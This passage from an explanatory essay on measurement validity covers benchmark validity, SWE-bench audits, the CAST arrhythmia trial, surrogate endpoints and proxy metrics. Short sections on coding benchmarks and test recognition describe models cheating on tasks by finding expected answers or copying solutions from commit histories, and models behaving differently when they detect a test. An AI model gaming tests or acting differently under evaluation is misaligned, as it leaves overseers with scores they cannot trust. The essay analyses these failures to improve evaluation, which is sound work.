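Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, provided a check that doesn't require settling this dispute. They pointed out that every test combines a trait with a method, such as a written exam or a teacher's rating, and that the method also affects the scores. To separate the two effects, researchers have to measure at least two traits by at least two methods.

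In this invented example, the traits are arithmetic and reading, and the methods are a multiple-choice exam and teachers' ratings. The figures in brackets show how consistent each measure is when repeated.

| | Arithmetic, exam | Reading, exam | Arithmetic, teacher | Reading, teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, exam | (0.90) | | | |
| Reading, exam | 0.65 | (0.88) | | |
| Arithmetic, teacher | 0.40 | 0.25 | (0.80) | |
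| Reading, teacher | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.70 | (0.82) |

Exam scores correlate with teachers' ratings at 0.40 in arithmetic and 0.42 in reading. Campbell and Fiske called this kind of agreement between different measures of the same trait convergent validity. These correlations should be higher than those between measures that share neither trait nor method, and they are. Exam scores in one subject correlate with teachers' ratings in the other at only 0.25 and 0.22, so the measures do pick up something specific to each subject.

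They should also be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method, and here the measures fail. Exam scores in arithmetic correlate more strongly with exam scores in reading (0.65) than with teachers' ratings in arithmetic (0.40). Perhaps some pupils are good at multiple-choice questions of any kind, and teachers rate pupils they like highly in everything. Of course, pupils who are good at arithmetic may really tend to be good at reading, but that would raise the 0.25 and the 0.22 as well. Someone who saw only the exam's high reliability of 0.90 would have noticed nothing wrong. (With three or more traits, Campbell and Fiske also checked whether the traits relate to one another in the same pattern under every method.)

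Published tests often did worse than this invented one. In data from 1934, schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates' courtesy correlated 0.74 with their ratings of the same classmates' honesty, but only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy.

Campbell and Fiske also gave an example of a test whose scores did not justify its name. Researchers in the 1930s gave people a test of social intelligence and a test of general mental alertness. Among six selected subtests, the three for social intelligence had an average correlation of 0.28 with one another and 0.33 with mental alertness subtests of a different kind. The social intelligence test measured something, but these results gave no reason to think that it measured a separate ability.

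Researchers still use the method, and Marsh et al. have recently extended it with latent correlations, which correct for random error in the measures.

### 445 benchmarks

A language model benchmark is usually named after a construct, such as reasoning, safety or coding ability. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) examines how well benchmark developers justify these names. The review began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, which a keyword search narrowed to 2,189. A language model then removed papers that clearly didn't qualify, and 29 experts reviewed the remaining 522 by hand and kept 445.

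For each benchmark, the reviewers recorded what it was supposed to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored the answers and what its creators claimed. They found that:

- 78 per cent of the papers defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested.
- Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.
- 81 per cent relied at least partly on exact matching, which counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to the expected one.
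- 16 per cent used error estimates or statistical tests to compare models.
- 53 per cent offered some evidence for construct validity, and 35 per cent compared the new benchmark with others on a similar subject.

The low figure for statistics matters because the reported differences between models are often small. With 500 tasks, as with 500 human labels, the standard error can be nearly two percentage points, so a one-point lead over another model may well be luck.

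The review counts what papers report, and a benchmark can be valid without a published argument for its validity or invalid despite one. Two reviewers read each of 46 of the papers, and their agreement was only moderate. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, including some of the ones developers quote most often. Still, if nearly half of the papers give no reason to think their benchmark measures what they say it does, readers can't rely on a benchmark's name to tell what it measures.

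Bean and colleagues show how a benchmark can mislead even when its tasks seem suitable. Some benchmarks take their questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators, so the questions use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on them therefore doesn't predict how well it will handle large, awkward numbers.

They also assess GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and find it a generally valid measure of grade-school mathematics. Its creators checked the problems and gave their own model a calculator so that arithmetic errors wouldn't hide its reasoning. But models do noticeably worse on new problems of the same kind, which suggests that the originals were in some models' training data. The creators also recommend GSM8K for testing "informal reasoning", a much wider construct. A model that can solve grade-school word problems may be unable to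 follow a legal argument. The items and scoring are mostly fine, so the problem here is the inference drawn from the score.

### Which claim needs which evidence?

The same score can support one claim and fail to support another. A framework that Salaudeen and colleagues published in 2025 therefore starts from the claim that someone wants to make. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses it to judge evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and lists its five kinds of validity: construct, content, criterion, external and consequential. Applied to a coding benchmark, they might work like this:

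| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model can fix bugs in open-source Python projects | The tasks cover the kinds of bug that come up there (content) |
| The model is good at software engineering | Scores agree with other measures of engineering skill and differ from measures of memory (construct), and they match an accepted standard, such as expert review (criterion) |
| The model will do well on our company's code | Results hold up on other code and in other working conditions (external) |
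| We should let the model change our code without review | Someone has looked at what its mistakes would cost and who would bear them (consequential) |

Evidence for one row doesn't count as evidence for the next. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes that institutions write a "Validity Case" for each consequential claim. It warns against averaging the different kinds of evidence into a single score, because strong evidence of one kind could then hide a serious gap in another. This is close to Borsboom and Wijsen's objection to Messick, although the proposal covers uses and consequences, as Messick wanted.

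*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) suggests wording for reporting results. Researchers who give AI assistance to a randomly chosen group may write that the assignment caused an average change of a certain size, but they shouldn't write that AI improves the skill unless they specify the form of assistance, what they estimated and the period of the study.

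### Two coding tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. A model gets the code and a description of a problem, and has to change the code to solve it. A program then runs tests the model hasn't seen. OpenAI published it in August 2024, after people had reviewed the tasks, and it became a standard way for companies to report how well their models write code.

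In February 2026, OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. Its staff had audited 138 tasks that o3, one of its older models, didn't solve consistently, and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). Some tests rejected correct solutions, and some task descriptions left out things that the tests required. Some of the problems had also appeared in models' training data, since the projects are public.

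The 59.4 per cent isn't an estimate for the whole set, because OpenAI looked where it was most likely to find faults. But 82 tasks are 16.4 per cent of the 500. If nobody could pass those 82 without having seen the answer, the highest score a model could earn fairly would be 83.6 per cent. The best published score had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and people could easily have taken this slow rise as a sign that models had stopped improving, when there was little left for them to gain. (The true ceiling is probably somewhat higher, because a model can sometimes guess what a faulty test wants.)

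The audit found three different faults. A test that rejects correct code is a fault in the scoring, and a description that leaves out a requirement is a fault in the item. When a model has already seen the solution, the item and its scoring may be sound. The problem is then with the model being tested, and the same task would still work for a model that had never seen the solution.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. It is a harder set from Scale AI, with 731 public tasks in four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. OpenAI later audited this set too and withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, which would be about 220 of the 731.

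*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit of the whole set, which put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24 per cent. Some tests require the model to give part of the program the same name the original programmers chose, even though the task description doesn't mention it. However well it programs, a model can pass such a test only by luck or from memory. The two audits may disagree partly because a task can be broken without being unsolvable, for instance if its tests are too easy to pass.

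The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* traces the faults to how the set was built. Tasks from real projects come with tests that programmers wrote to check their own solution, and these can be too strict for anyone who solves the problem differently. The article also reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the set because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code. Testers had set up the tasks in a way that let models find the answers, which made the tasks irrelevantly easy in Messick's terms.

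### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Code that a programmer would send back can also pass the tests. The maintainers who look after an open-source project read each proposed change before adding it. They care whether others can understand the code, whether it follows the project's conventions and whether it breaks something the tests don't cover.

In a research update of August 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported giving 18 real tasks from open-source projects to an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests 38 per cent of the time, but none of the passing code was ready to add to the project without further changes. In 2026 METR asked maintainers to review solutions to SWE-bench Verified tasks by agents from 2024 and 2025. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests. Newer models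 may do better.

The tests in these studies may work perfectly, but they check only whether the program does what it should, which is just part of what makes a change acceptable. This is construct underrepresentation, and the mistake is to infer from "passes the tests" that the change "does the job". Ignoring code quality makes a model look better than it is, whereas the faults that OpenAI found make it look worse, because the tests reject correct solutions. The two errors may not cancel out, since they affect different tasks and different claims.

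### One model, several scores

A language model needs a program, called a harness, to show it the task, pass on its actions and control how much of its earlier work it can still see. Suppose a model solves 60 per cent of the tasks in a benchmark with a plain harness that the testers use for every model, and 95 per cent with a harness that its developer designed to manage what the model can still see.

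The two scores may both be correct, because one test measured the model with a plain harness and the other measured it with a harness suited to it. The higher score is more useful for judging what the best available system can do. The lower score is better for comparing the model with those of other companies, because every model then gets the same harness, though that harness may suit some models better than others. It would be a mistake to compare the 95 per cent with another model's score on the plain harness and attribute the whole difference to the model.

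Scoring can have a similar effect. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The estimate depends on how the tester scores attempts in which the model cheats.

How a tester scores cheating can change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks that take a person four hours. It solves 45 honestly, fails 35 and cheats on 20, for example by finding the expected answer in a file. If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds 45 per cent of the time, and its time horizon is below four hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 65 per cent. If the tester drops the 20 cheating attempts, the rate is 45 out of 80, or 56 per cent. Both of these higher rates put the time horizon above four hours.

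The disagreement comes from the scoring, but no scoring rule can recover the missing information, which is whether the model could have solved those 20 tasks honestly. To drop them is to assume that it cheated as often on tasks it could do as on tasks it couldn't. To count them as failures makes sense for someone who wants to know how much useful work the model will do, and less sense for someone who wants to know what it is able to do. (Why a model might learn to cheat in the first place is a question about its training.)

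### When a model recognises the test

This section has so far assumed that a model behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. But a model might behave differently when it detects signs of a test, such as an unusually tidy problem or an invented company, much as drivers slow down for speed cameras. Its score would then accurately measure its behaviour under test but be a poor guide to its behaviour in use. Better items, stricter scoring and more test cases wouldn't help while those signs remained, because every case would still be unrepresentative in the same way. This is a problem of external validity, which is whether results from one setting hold in another. Testers can make tests look more like ordinary use, or compare the results with records of what the model does when people use it.

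### Does a flawed test still rank models correctly?

Many people use a benchmark only to find out which model is better. With any proxy for comparing candidates, an error that affects all of them equally doesn't change their order. Suppose 30 of 100 tasks are broken and reject every solution. Model A solves 60 of the 70 sound tasks, and model B solves 50. A still ranks ahead of B, although both scores underestimate what the models can do and the gap is 10 points instead of the about 14 it would be on the sound tasks alone.

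In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used for years to compare image-recognition programs. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could. The programs' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs, so the old scores had been a poor guide to how well the programs would do on similar photographs. But the programs ranked in nearly the same order on both sets.

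The argument depends on the errors being roughly the same for every model. Suppose that model B has seen the original solutions to 15 of the 30 broken tasks and reproduces them, including the names that the tests require. It now scores 65 against A's 60, despite being worse at programming. This is a concern for the two coding sets, because their audits found both tests that nobody could pass fairly and signs that models remembered or copied solutions. Models can differ in their training data and access to commit histories, whereas most of the programs in the ImageNet study were trained on the same photographs.

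A test can rank models correctly and still misstate how capable they are. OpenAI uses evaluations to help decide which safeguards a model needs before release. If every score on such a test is 15 points too low, the company can still tell which of its models is the most capable, but it may wrongly conclude that none of them has reached the level that requires further safeguards.

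## When can a surrogate outcome replace the real one in a decision?

A count of irregular heartbeats can predict who will die after a heart attack but still be a poor guide to whether a drug that removes those beats will save lives, because the drug may remove them without changing the underlying risk of death.

When medical researchers judge a treatment by an earlier or cheaper outcome instead of the final one, they call that outcome a surrogate. Cancer researchers use tumour size as a surrogate for survival, and economists may use test scores as a surrogate for adult earnings.

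### The CAST trial

In the 1980s, doctors often gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress extra heartbeats (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991, *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*). Doctors knew that these beats correlated with deaths, and they also had a plausible mechanism, which *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes. An extra beat occurs when the left ventricle contracts before it has filled, and such beats can degenerate into ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart stops pumping. A drug that prevents the beats should therefore prevent some of the deaths.

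Nobody knew whether suppressing extra heartbeats after a heart attack prevented deaths. After an encouraging pilot study, the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded a full trial, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). Enrolment began at 27 centres in June 1987, according to the trial's register entry, as reproduced by the data company Veeva. The patients had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour, with mild symptoms or none. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) reports an average age of 61 and lists fainting from arrhythmia as a reason for exclusion.

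Before the comparison began, doctors tried encainide, flecainide or moricizine on each patient to find a drug that suppressed the extra heartbeats. They found one for 1,727 of the first 2,309 patients, and only these patients were randomly assigned to that drug or a placebo. So for everyone who got an active drug, it had already improved the surrogate outcome.

*Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results for encainide and flecainide after an average of ten months:

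| | Drug (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |
| Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |

Patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die as those on placebo (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The trial's safety monitoring board saw the figures on 11 April 1989 "to its surprise" (editorial, *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*), and the investigators stopped giving both drugs. In the final count, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs and 26 of 743 on placebo had died (NEJM Journal Watch, 1991).

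The drugs increased the kind of death they were supposed to prevent. They also increased deaths from other heart problems, mainly shock after a new heart attack, and the investigators couldn't explain why. Fainting, heart failure and non-fatal heart attacks were no more common on the drugs than on placebo. A doctor who saw one of these patients every month would have found fewer extra heartbeats and no sign of the higher risk of death.

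The investigators concluded that doctors shouldn't give encainide or flecainide to patients like these, and left open whether the result applied to anyone else. They kept testing moricizine under a changed protocol, described in *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992). They stopped that part early too, after an excess of deaths in the first two weeks of treatment.

Later guidelines warned against flecainide in many other kinds of heart disease. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* argues that they went too far, because CAST had no data on those patients. The objection is fair, since a treatment effect found in one population, like a correlation, may not hold in another. But the surrogate still failed in the patients CAST studied, because extra beats predicted death and yet suppressing them with these drugs caused more deaths.

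### Prentice's criteria

In 1989, the year the investigators stopped the two drugs, the statistician Ross Prentice published criteria for a valid surrogate. The treatment has to affect the surrogate, it has to affect the final outcome, and the surrogate has to predict the final outcome. The fourth criterion is the demanding one. Once we know a patient's surrogate, knowing which treatment she had must tell us nothing more about her final outcome. With *T* for the treatment, *U* for the surrogate and *V* for the final outcome,

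$$V\perp T\mid U,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad P(V\mid U,T)=P(V\mid U).$$

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the bar means "given". In CAST, the criterion requires that patients with the same number of extra beats die at the same rate whether they take the drug or the placebo. The number of extra beats would have to capture all of the drug's effects on survival, good or bad.

To check the criterion, a researcher needs data on the treatment, the surrogate and the final outcome for the same people. But by then she has already waited for the final outcome and can compare it between the two groups directly. Often one dataset contains the treatment and the surrogate, and another contains the surrogate and the outcome. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Surrogate Index* that such data cannot show the criterion to be false.

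Even with complete data, the criterion is hard to confirm because it requires a difference to be zero, and a small trial may miss a difference that exists. Freedman and colleagues therefore proposed estimating the share of the treatment's effect that the surrogate explains, as *Validation of a Longitudinal Marker as a Surrogate Using Mediation Analysis* recounts. But calculating this share involves dividing by the total effect, so the estimate is very uncertain when the total effect is small.

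Even in a randomised trial, comparing patients who share a surrogate value can mislead. Suppose two patients both have two extra heartbeats an hour, one on the drug and one on placebo. The patient on the drug might have had twenty without it, and so may have a more badly damaged heart than the other. If he is more likely to die, the drug may not be the cause. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that such a comparison isn't equivalent to an experiment that sets the surrogate's value. For this reason, a surrogate can pass the fourth criterion without lying on the causal path from drug to survival. A surrogate that passes for one drug may also fail for the next, because the side effects can differ.

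### The surrogate paradox

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 per cent of untreated patients have an arrhythmia, and that 10 per cent of patients with it die within a year, compared with 4 per cent of those without it. Then 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6 per cent of untreated patients die. A new drug cuts the share with arrhythmia to 20 per cent. If nothing else changes, deaths should fall to 5.2 per cent. But if the drug also adds 4 percentage points to everyone's risk of death by some other route, deaths rise to 9.2 per cent.

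| | Share with arrhythmia | Risk with arrhythmia | Risk without | Deaths overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 60% | 10% | 4% | 7.6% |
| Drug, as predicted | 20% | 10% | 4% | 5.2% |
| Drug, with direct harm | 20% | 14% | 8% | 9.2% |

Among 1,000 patients, suppressing the arrhythmia saves 24 lives, but the treatment's direct harm kills 40, so 16 more people die. Any direct harm that raised the death rate by more than 2.4 percentage points would have outweighed the benefit. A doctor who follows only treated patients won't notice the extra deaths, because treated patients without arrhythmia still die less often than those with it (8 per cent against 14).

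In what statisticians call the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses arrhythmia drugs as its example.

Tyler VanderWeele described three ways the paradox can arise, and *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* turns them into questions to ask about any proposed surrogate. The invented drug illustrates the simplest of the three, in which the treatment has a direct effect on the outcome, bypassing the surrogate.

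Confounding, in which a hidden common cause affects both the surrogate and the outcome, can produce the paradox without any direct effect. Suppose an infection is severe in half the patients, and high fever occurs in 80 per cent of severe cases and 20 per cent of mild ones. Fever helps fight the infection, lowering the risk of death from 24 to 20 per cent in severe cases and from 6 to 2 per cent in mild ones. Patients with fever still die more often than those without it (16.4 per cent against 9.6 per cent), because most of them have severe infections. A drug that abolished fever and did nothing else would raise deaths from 13 to 15 per cent.

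The remaining possibility is that the treatment changes the surrogate in some people, while changing it would help others. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure only in patients of type A, whose risk of death rises by 1 percentage point when their pressure falls. In type B patients, who are equally common, lower pressure would reduce the risk by 5 points, but the drug doesn't affect their pressure. On average the drug lowers blood pressure, and on average lower pressure would reduce the risk by 2 points. Yet the drug raises the average risk by half a point. So a surrogate can mislead even when it is proven to affect the outcome and not just correlate with it, as *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) stresses.

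*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule out the paradox. First, a better surrogate must go with a better outcome in both the treated and untreated groups. Second, the treatment must shift the whole distribution of the surrogate in the good direction. Third, at any given value of the surrogate, treated patients must do better than untreated ones. The invented arrhythmia drug meets the first two conditions but fails the third, and nobody could discover that failure without counting deaths in both groups.

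Before mortality data are available, experts have to answer VanderWeele's questions by judgement. A cardiologist in 1987 might well have answered "probably not" to all of them.

### Comparing effects across trials

Judgement matters less when there is a record of earlier trials that measured both outcomes. For each trial *i*, researchers calculate the treatment's effect on the surrogate, Δ*U*, and its effect on the final outcome, Δ*V*. They then fit a line through the trials:

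$$\Delta V_i=a+b\,\Delta U_i+\text{error}.$$

The trial-level *R*² is the share of the variation in Δ*V* that the line accounts for. If it is close to 1, the effect on the surrogate predicts the effect on the final outcome well. The trial-level *R*² can differ greatly from the correlation between the surrogate and the final outcome among patients. For example, in every trial of a set of cancer drugs, patients whose tumours shrink may live longer because they were healthier to begin with, yet the drugs that shrink the most tumours may not extend life any more than the others.

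*Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* describes a framework, accepted by many health agencies, for ranking the evidence that supports a surrogate. The weakest evidence is biological plausibility. Correlation between the surrogate and the real outcome among patients is stronger, and the strongest is agreement across randomised trials between treatments' effects on the surrogate and their effects on the real outcome. Before the CAST trial, the use of extra heartbeats as a surrogate was supported by the first two kinds of evidence.

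Whether a disease has a good surrogate can depend on its stage. *A framework to evaluate surrogate endpoints at the trial level* (2026) assessed 18 published analyses of surrogates for survival in colorectal cancer. In patients whose cancer hadn't spread to distant organs, survival without the disease returning had a median *R*² of 0.92. In patients whose cancer had spread, the median was 0.55 for the time until it grew again ("progression-free survival") and 0.33 for the share of patients whose tumours shrank.

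Germany's health technology institute is stricter, and treats a surrogate as reliable only if the lower end of the confidence interval for the correlation *R* is at least 0.85, according to *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment*. The paper also recommends validating a surrogate separately for each class of drug. This is sensible because a new class may have a new direct effect on the outcome, but it makes the method least useful for new classes, where a surrogate would save the most time.

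Many drug approvals rest on much less evidence. Under the accelerated approval pathway, which began in 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a drug for a serious condition if its effect on a surrogate is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The manufacturer must then run confirmatory trials. *Confirming Hope*, from the Federation of American Scientists, cites a review of 15 FDA validation studies of cancer surrogates, only one of which found a strong correlation with survival. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* found that selected British cancer drug appraisals reported a measure of association for 6 of 37 surrogates.

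Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* that about 179,000 people in Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people, received cancer drugs early through accelerated approvals granted between 2012 and 2020. About 80 per cent of them received drugs for uses that the FDA later fully approved, but only 45 per cent received drugs for uses with a survival benefit.

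One reason for the gap is that more than half of accelerated approvals also relied on surrogates in their confirmatory trials, and that kind of confirmation can't show that the surrogate is wrong. But not all of the other 55 per cent of patients count as failures of the surrogate. A drug can spare patients pain without extending their lives, and a trial may be too small to detect an extension. *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* simulated cancer screening trials in which the surrogate was valid. The trials detected an effect on the surrogate 76 per cent of the time but an effect on deaths only 37 per cent, so a single trial with a clear effect on the surrogate and no detected effect on deaths doesn't refute the surrogate.

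### Twenty patients or sixteen hundred

The same difference in statistical power is the main argument for using surrogates at all. Return to the invented arrhythmia drug. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall in arrhythmia from 60 to 20 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent level of significance, a trial needs about 20 patients in each group. To detect the hoped-for fall in deaths from 7.6 to 5.2 per cent, it needs about 1,600 in each group, and a year's wait. (Detecting the harm, a rise to 9.2 per cent, would take about 4,700.)

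People can die while they wait for the larger trial. Congress and the FDA were under pressure from the HIV epidemic when the accelerated pathway began. In *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026) credit the pathway with early access to HIV drugs and to imatinib, which transformed the treatment of one form of leukaemia. Merck claims that the pathway got its cancer drug Keytruda to patients about three years sooner. Kaltenboeck and colleagues also cite an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had added 263,000 years of life across 911,000 patients by 2022.

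Naci and colleagues, who studied only Medicare patients, estimated a gain of about 76,000 years of life, with three approvals accounting for 68 per cent of it. Medicare spent about $263,000 extra per year of life gained, ranging from $26,000 for melanoma to $4.5 million for breast cancer. Approving drugs on the basis of surrogate outcomes can therefore do a lot of good even if most of those drugs do little. Whether the cost is acceptable depends on how soon someone identifies the drugs that do little. In 2022 federal inspectors found that 35 of 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials had missed the original completion dates. A law passed that year allows the FDA to require that confirmatory trials be under way when it grants approval.

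The case for a surrogate is strongest when patients face early death without treatment, the effect on the surrogate is large, and a trial of the final outcome has already started. In CAST, by contrast, most patients had few symptoms, and 97 per cent of those on placebo were still alive after ten months, so they had less to gain and more to lose from an untested drug.

### The surrogate index

Economists often have to wait longer than doctors, since a programme for schoolchildren may take decades to affect earnings. Athey and colleagues combine several short-term outcomes into one prediction, which they call a surrogate index. They start from an older, observational dataset *O* with both short-term and long-term outcomes, and use it to predict the long-term outcome from the surrogates *U* and background facts *X* such as age:

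$$\hat V(u,x)=\mathbb{E}_O[V\mid U=u,X=x].$$

They then calculate this prediction for everyone in a new experiment and subtract the control group's average from the treated group's. Suppose a teaching programme raises maths scores by 5 points and reading scores by 2. In the older data, the graduation rate is 0.4 percentage points higher for each extra maths point and 0.3 higher for each extra reading point. The estimated effect on graduation is 5 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.3, or 2.6 percentage points.

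The estimate is right on average under three assumptions. Treatment assignment must be as good as random, given the background facts. The surrogates must together meet Prentice's fourth criterion. The relation between the surrogates and the outcome must be the same in the older data as in the experiment. Athey and colleagues call this third assumption comparability.

Using several surrogates makes the second assumption more believable. Clicks may predict purchases in data on informative advertisements, but a misleading advertisement can attract clicks from people who don't want the product. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website to the index will probably reduce the error.

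Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a 1980s Californian programme that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside County, 4,405 people were in the programme and 1,040 were in a control group. Over nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. They tried to recover this figure from the first few quarters of Riverside's data, using an index built from data on 13,725 people in three other places.

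| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

The early effect faded, so anyone who assumed it would last would have estimated nearly twice the true figure. The index came close to the true figure after six quarters, seven and a half years before the full results. It was also more precise, with a standard error about a third smaller.

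This result is impressive, but the index had to predict only part of the target. The target was an average over all 36 quarters, including the first six, which contributed about 2 of the 6.4 points (11.7 × 6/36). Someone also had to decide how many quarters to observe. After one quarter the index was far too low, and nobody could have known in advance that six would be enough.

Because GAIN's long-term results exist, Athey and colleagues could also check the assumptions. Once they accounted for six quarters of surrogates, being in the programme no longer helped to predict long-term employment, as Prentice's criterion requires. But comparability failed its test, because the employment rate over the nine years was about 1 percentage point lower for people in Riverside than for people elsewhere with the same early record. If that gap is the same for everyone in Riverside, it cancels when we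 subtract the control group's result from the treated group's, which may be why the estimate was still good.

If we drop either assumption, the data can't establish whether the effect is positive or negative. Without Prentice's criterion, the effect could be anywhere from −18.6 to +12.4 points. If we keep that criterion but drop comparability, the range is −7.6 to +19.4. Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies, so that researchers evaluating a new job-training programme have a record to rely on.

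### Choosing a proxy from past experiments

Large internet companies already have such a record from the thousands of A/B tests they run, which show randomly chosen users different versions of a product. The outcome they care about, which they call the north star, might be how many users still subscribe after 90 days, but they want to choose a version sooner than that.

In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) analysed 200 Netflix tests covering 1,098 versions. They used 14 days of data to predict results at day 63, and the conclusions matched those from direct measurement about 95 per cent of the time. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because if only a tenth of the versions had made a clear improvement, always answering "no improvement" would have been right 90 per cent of the time. For the versions worth launching, they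 report figures of 79 and 65 per cent. *PROXIMA* (2026) interprets the 79 per cent as precision, meaning that the later data supported 79 per cent of the launches indicated by the index. The 65 per cent is recall, so the index missed about a third of the versions that the later data would have favoured.

With hundreds of past tests, a company can also choose a proxy by comparing effects across tests, as medical researchers do across trials. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* uses these tests to calculate the best weighted combination of several simple metrics. However, each test measures the proxy and the real outcome on the same users, so chance differences between groups can affect both. If one group happens to contain keener users, its clicks and subscriptions will both be higher, even when the two versions are identical. The estimated effects on clicks and subscriptions would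 then correlate across tests even if no version had any effect, so analysts have to separate this shared noise from the real effects.

The proxy that tracks the long-term north star most closely may be too insensitive to be useful. *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) found that the more sensitive a proxy was in the short term, the less well it detected movements in the north star. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) recommends averaging the two when both are available, with more weight on the north star in large experiments, where it is precise, and more on the proxy when it has a good track record. A company with a good proxy should then run more experiments and make each one smaller.

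*Powerful A/B-Testing Metrics and Where to Find Them* (2024) proposes using past tests to count a metric's errors, including cases where it moves significantly in the wrong direction. Those cases resemble the surrogate paradox, and an average correlation can hide them. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) used 123 past Netflix tests to estimate how much the north star metric would have gained if the company had launched whatever each candidate rule recommended. A new proxy did better than the old one, and Netflix adopted it.

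The analysts picked those 123 tests for their similarity to the tests they expected to run next, mostly changes to features such as the recommendation algorithm. The results show how the proxy performed on changes that teams designed before it became the company's measure of success. Teams that know about the new metric may make changes unlike any in the 123 tests.

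## When does a lower training loss mean a better result?

Netflix's analysts had to assume that future tests would resemble the 123 past ones. Some proxies in machine learning don't need a record of past tests, because there is a proof that a low enough value of the proxy guarantees a good result on the target. The best-known proofs concern classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into classes, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail.

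### Why developers don't train on error counts

A spam filter should make few errors, but the number of errors is a poor training signal. A small change to the filter's parameters usually changes none of its classifications, so the error count stays the same and doesn't show how to adjust the parameters. Developers therefore minimise a smoother quantity, called a surrogate loss, and count the errors afterwards.

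Suppose the filter gives each email *x* a score *f*(*x*) and treats it as spam if the score is positive. Let *y* be +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. The margin, α = *y f*(*x*), is then positive when the verdict is right and negative when it is wrong. Two common surrogates depend on the size of the margin as well as its sign:

$$\text{hinge loss: }\varphi(\alpha)=\max(1-\alpha,\,0),\qquad\text{exponential loss: }\varphi(\alpha)=e^{-\alpha}.$$

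An email with a margin of 2 adds nothing to the hinge loss and 0.14 to the exponential loss. An email with a margin of −2 adds 3 to the hinge loss and 7.4 to the exponential loss. Both functions are convex, which means roughly that their graphs never bend downwards. For simple classifiers, this guarantees that training can't get stuck in a dip above the lowest point.

In *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) worked out which surrogates lead to the right verdicts. Take emails that all look the same to the filter, and let η be the share of them that are spam. If the filter gives them the score α, their average loss is

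$$C_\eta(\alpha)=\eta\,\varphi(\alpha)+(1-\eta)\,\varphi(-\alpha).$$

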